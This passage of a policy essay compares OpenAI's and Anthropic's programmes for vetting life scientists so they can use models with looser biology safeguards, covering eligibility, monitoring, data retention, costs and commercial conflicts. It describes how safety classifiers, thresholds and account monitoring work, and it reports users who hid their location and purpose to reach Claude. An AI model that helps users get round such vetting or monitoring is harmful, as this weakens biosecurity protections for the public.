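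Scientists who want access to the general models apply through an OpenAI form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and their research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, laboratory support and supervised teaching. OpenAI limits each customer to the activities in its approved application.

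The form gives more information about permitted purposes than about which blocked answers become available. If this tier works like the 2025 programme, users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still no help with weapons.

Customers do much of the monitoring. The form asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who oversees access. They must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary. Customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if use that breaks the terms leads to a third-party claim, unless they are government bodies legally barred from agreeing to this.

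These conditions address risks that a check on the applicant would miss, since a respectable institute can employ someone dangerous and an outsider can steal an employee's password. The institute is better placed than OpenAI to notice either, because it knows what the employee is supposed to be working on.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's restricted models are called Mythos. Each shares its underlying model with the public Fable model with the same number, so vetting changes the safeguards a scientist faces but not the model.

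Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to only a small set of vetted organisations. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes Anthropic's description of the Life Sciences Verification Program as an "invite-only beta" with reduced biology safeguards for advanced researchers. Scientists could not get access by paying more, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the same list price.

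IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, collected inconsistent accounts of what Mythos 5.1 still blocked. Microsoft, which sells access to Anthropic's models, described it as having "full cyber and bio capabilities". According to Anthropic's developer guide, the model's classifiers covered the same categories as Fable 5's. IntuitionLabs concluded that vetted users faced the same kinds of check with a different threshold. That would fit both accounts if Microsoft was describing the model's abilities and not its filter.

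According to Anthropic's figures in the same article, the August update reduced total fallbacks by about 67% on Claude.ai but by only 7% on the developer platform. Many fallbacks on the developer platform may have had nothing to do with biology. But laboratories that build Claude into their own software use that platform, and the figures suggest that many of them could not rely on better filters alone.

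By November Anthropic was taking applications. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, life scientists can apply through the programme for advanced capabilities, and those who pass can use Mythos 5.2. The page lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and future models as open to security teams through a parallel scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, but lists only Mythos 5.2 for life scientists. A laboratory that wanted a cheaper model without the broad filter might therefore have to pay for the most capable one.

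Anthropic does not explain on that page what it checks, how it sorts applicants into tiers or which subjects remain off limits to them. OpenAI's form is more informative because a laboratory can read the contract before applying.

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. This could deter a laboratory with confidential data. The company is preparing a system that runs the same automated checks on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible security customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements can keep them for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

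How much a scientist gains from verification depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of computer-based scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small, probably because few of the tasks involved biology that the filter covers. It can be much wider in the restricted areas, as LatchBio's results for Fable 5.1 show.

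### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exemptions, from May 2025 | Customers who ask the support team | Individual judgement | Answers the classifiers would block | Usage policy, and presumably trained refusals |
| OpenAI's special access programme, 2025 | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security, governance, intended use | More detailed dual-use answers | Block on weapons help, close monitoring |
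| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research, 2026 | Organisations, with or without an existing contract | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, internal controls | General models for approved biology work | Limits on use, 24-hour reporting, possible suspension |
| GPT-Rosalind, from April 2026 | Eligible organisations, at first only US enterprises | Public benefit, governance, secure environment | Specialised biology model | Access for approved users only |
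| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, 2026 | Invited researchers at first, applicants by November | Vetting, with few public details | Mythos 5.2 with reduced biology safeguards | Classifiers, by the account of Mythos 5.1, and 30-day data retention |

A laboratory can ask OpenAI for looser limits on its general models without buying GPT-Rosalind, the company's specialised model. Anthropic links the looser limits to its most capable model. OpenAI also relies more on the customer's institution, while Anthropic's published conditions include more detail about the data it keeps.

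### A virology group without a contract

Suppose a virology professor at a European university leads a group of two postdoctoral researchers and three doctoral students. The group studies a virus that infects cattle and wants help improving a vaccine. They pay for ordinary Claude and ChatGPT accounts, and the university has no enterprise contract with either company.

In 2025, researchers outside the United States who were not enterprise customers could have asked Anthropic's support team for an exemption. OpenAI's special access programme would have been closed to them if they had no service agreement or account representative. They would also have been ineligible for GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, which was limited to enterprise customers in the United States.

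The best route for researchers seeking access at OpenAI is now Trusted Access for Biology Research. Researchers can apply even if they do not yet have an OpenAI organisation number, and OpenAI applies its standard services agreement to customers who have not signed one. Vaccine development is an approved use, and virology fits a university's mission.

The professor's main difficulty would be signing the form, because whoever submits it must have authority to bind the organisation and must have obtained all its internal approvals. A professor can seldom sign for a university, so the application would go to the university's legal office, which would have to consider the promise to cover OpenAI's costs. A public university might qualify for the exception for government bodies, but a private one would not.

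The university probably has a misconduct policy and a way to report concerns. It might have to appoint someone to review who has access and watch for misuse. Applicants tick the controls that apply to them on the form, and it is unclear whether a missing one would disqualify the group. The doctoral students could presumably use the service once the university joined.

GPT-Rosalind has been open to eligible organisations outside the United States since September. The group's research should meet the public-benefit test, but six people working on personal laptops would struggle to meet the requirement for a secure, well-managed environment. They would have a better chance if the university submitted a joint application for several laboratories.

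The group could join Anthropic's programme only by invitation until the programme opened to applicants. The group can now apply for Mythos 5.2, but it cannot judge its chances from the published criteria. It would also have to let Anthropic keep its prompts for 30 days, which might conflict with an agreement with a vaccine company.

While it waits, the group can use the public models for much of its work. OpenAI offers everyone a free plugin for Codex, its programming tool, that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Claude would answer the group's dual-use questions with Opus 5. The group would mainly lack detailed help with the virus itself, which is why it applied.

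### Who is left out

The two companies' pages on these programmes don't give the number of applicants, the approval rate or the usual waiting time. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a programme serves most of the scientists the filters block or a few dozen large customers.

The closest figure is for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing its restricted models with partners, which it extended to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. The count covers cybersecurity as well as biology. Even if all of them worked in biology, some countries have more life-science laboratories than that.

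OpenAI's general tier favours people backed by an institution. A biologist between jobs, an independent researcher or a member of a community laboratory has no organisation to vouch for them. A two-person company can hardly follow OpenAI's suggestion to divide sensitive duties between staff. Students have no authority to apply on their university's behalf, so they depend on it to apply.

The US export controls of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government was concerned about cybersecurity, but biologists lost access too. After the government approved a partial return on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The technology news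 site DIGIT reported that the company was still negotiating access for more partners in the US and abroad.

Verifying each user would make such an order easier to carry out selectively. In June, American scientists could have kept their access, but a foreign postdoctoral researcher in the same American laboratory would have lost it. Vetting would therefore have reduced the total disruption but concentrated it on fewer people.

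### What vetting adds

Vetting gives a developer information that the classifier lacks, so the developer can avoid blocking honest researchers without loosening the threshold for everyone. In the hypothetical example from the first section, the classifier blocks 95 of 100 harmful messages. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, all from people who study pathogens.

Suppose the company vets and exempts researchers who send three-quarters of that group's messages. If the false positives are spread evenly, they fall from 5,000 to 1,250. If one of the 100 harmful messages comes from a vetted account, only about one more gets through. But if attackers often pass the checks and half the harmful messages come from vetted accounts, the system blocks about 48 instead of 95. Researchers benefit equally in both cases, so the argument for vetting depends on how well it keeps attackers out.

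Vetting should work well against untrained attackers, the group both companies first designed their safeguards to stop. An untrained attacker can claim in a chat to make vaccines, but would find it much harder to get a university's legal office to sign a contract confirming it.

Vetting should work less well against the groups that worried Anthropic when it released Fable 5. A state weapons programme can employ trained scientists at a real institute with a respectable mission and a compliance department, and they would pass paperwork checks. The companies would therefore have to rely on monitoring, limits by country and blocking weapons help for everyone.

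In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had cut off several researchers that year because their activity looked close to weapons work. Tom's Guide, summarising The New York Times, said that the researchers had used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it and had hidden the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal for research on modifying a virus, work that can have legitimate aims. Anthropic could not tell whether any of them meant harm, but closed their accounts because they were doing sensitive work and concealing what they were doing.

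The report supports vetting in one respect, because concealment looks more suspicious when honest scientists can apply openly. But the people in this case apparently lived where Anthropic does not sell Claude, so they may have had no open route. Some of the concealment may have been an attempt to get around that restriction.

*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, notes that the finding met some scepticism. Anthropic may have stopped a weapons project, or an ordinary virology project whose staff had broken the company's rules on location.

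The episode shows that trained scientists use Claude for work near the boundary, and that Anthropic can identify at least some of them from their behaviour. Exempted customers would therefore still need monitoring. Vetted accounts make this easier, because a reviewer can compare an account's requests with the purpose stated in its application and contact the institution if they don't match.

### Cost and convenience

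Access takes scientists time and money. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A long analysis that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $20. A hundred of these in a month would cost $2,000, which a doctoral student would find harder to afford than a drug company would.

Anthropic has begun to subsidise scientists' use of its public products. Its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 subscription seats for a year, with standard seats free and larger ones at $15 a month. A separate programme gives researchers credits for using Claude, and Anthropic does a biosecurity assessment of each application to check that granting it would not speed up harmful work.

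These offers address the objection about price better than the one about access. A cheap subscription does not by itself lift the biology filter, so a virologist could have a free seat and still get answers from Opus 5. Anthropic already checks applications for credits, and could presumably use some of that information to offer verification to small laboratories. It would still need stronger evidence of who would use the less restricted model.

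The paperwork may be a greater obstacle than the price. A large company already has staff who sign contracts and review access, but a small laboratory has to take a scientist away from research to do this. The AI companies could reduce the burden by approving a whole university once and letting it add research groups, as universities already supervise dangerous biological work through their safety committees.

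### A private company as gatekeeper

Vetting lets a company decide whose research counts as legitimate. OpenAI reserves the right to end access "in its sole discretion", and its terms include no appeal process, so a group that had built a year's work around the model could lose access in a day.

An AI company needs some power to suspend a researcher's access without a hearing. If someone used a stolen account to ask about weapons, waiting for a hearing would defeat the purpose of monitoring. Suppliers of dangerous organisms also decide whom they will serve, and a scientist turned away by one AI company can apply to the other. But an emergency suspension can be reviewed later, and safety doesn't require the company that imposed it to make the final decision. The company could also easily publish its approval rate and set a deadline for answering applicants.

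Outsiders have also had little chance to check the risk assessment that makes vetting necessary. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for independent experts to verify Anthropic's key claims about chemical and biological danger.

IntuitionLabs, by contrast, reports that SecureBio reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, with 110 pages of further material, and that the safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's own test. The accounts may concern different models, or SecureBio's review may have become public after the other reviewers wrote. An outside review of the assessment is a check on Anthropic's view of the danger, but not on whether the company approves the right applicants.

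### Commercial interest

The companies both control access and profit from it. OpenAI restricts biology on its general models and sells a specialised model to organisations that pass its checks. It lists the consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain as partners that help customers adopt the specialised model. A critic could suspect that OpenAI limits its public models partly to sell the specialised one.

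OpenAI's general tier weakens the suspicion that the company restricts its general models to sell GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model, because a vetted laboratory can ask for looser limits without buying it. OpenAI also restricted dual-use answers in mid-2025, months before it had a specialised model to sell. Once that model exists, though, the company has less reason to make its general models better for biologists.

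Anthropic has a more direct conflict because it does biology itself. It has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and plans to research drugs for diseases it believes the industry neglects. According to Business Standard, it also bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and put the chief executive of the drug company Novartis on its board.

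Anthropic can use its own models without applying for access, while rival laboratories must pass its vetting. This may give Anthropic a valuable advantage. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 12 molecules designed by Mythos 5.1 had a hit rate of 50%, compared with 10% to 15% in most protein design projects. The sample is small and Anthropic ran the test, but the result is relevant because molecular design is one of the subjects that the public model routes to Opus 5.

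Anthropic told Reuters that it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies", and a spokesperson said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Deutscher inferred that Anthropic might license Claude's discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines. Many of these companies would then pay Anthropic for both Claude and licences, so it would lose money by turning them away. Anthropic would also still decide which laboratories could use Mythos to look for the same discoveries.

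The incentive to approve paying customers may be a bigger safety problem than the incentive to exclude rivals, because a company that earns money from each approved organisation has a reason to accept a weak application from a large one. An outside auditor could check for both biases by sampling approvals and rejections, without publishing any applicant's research plans.
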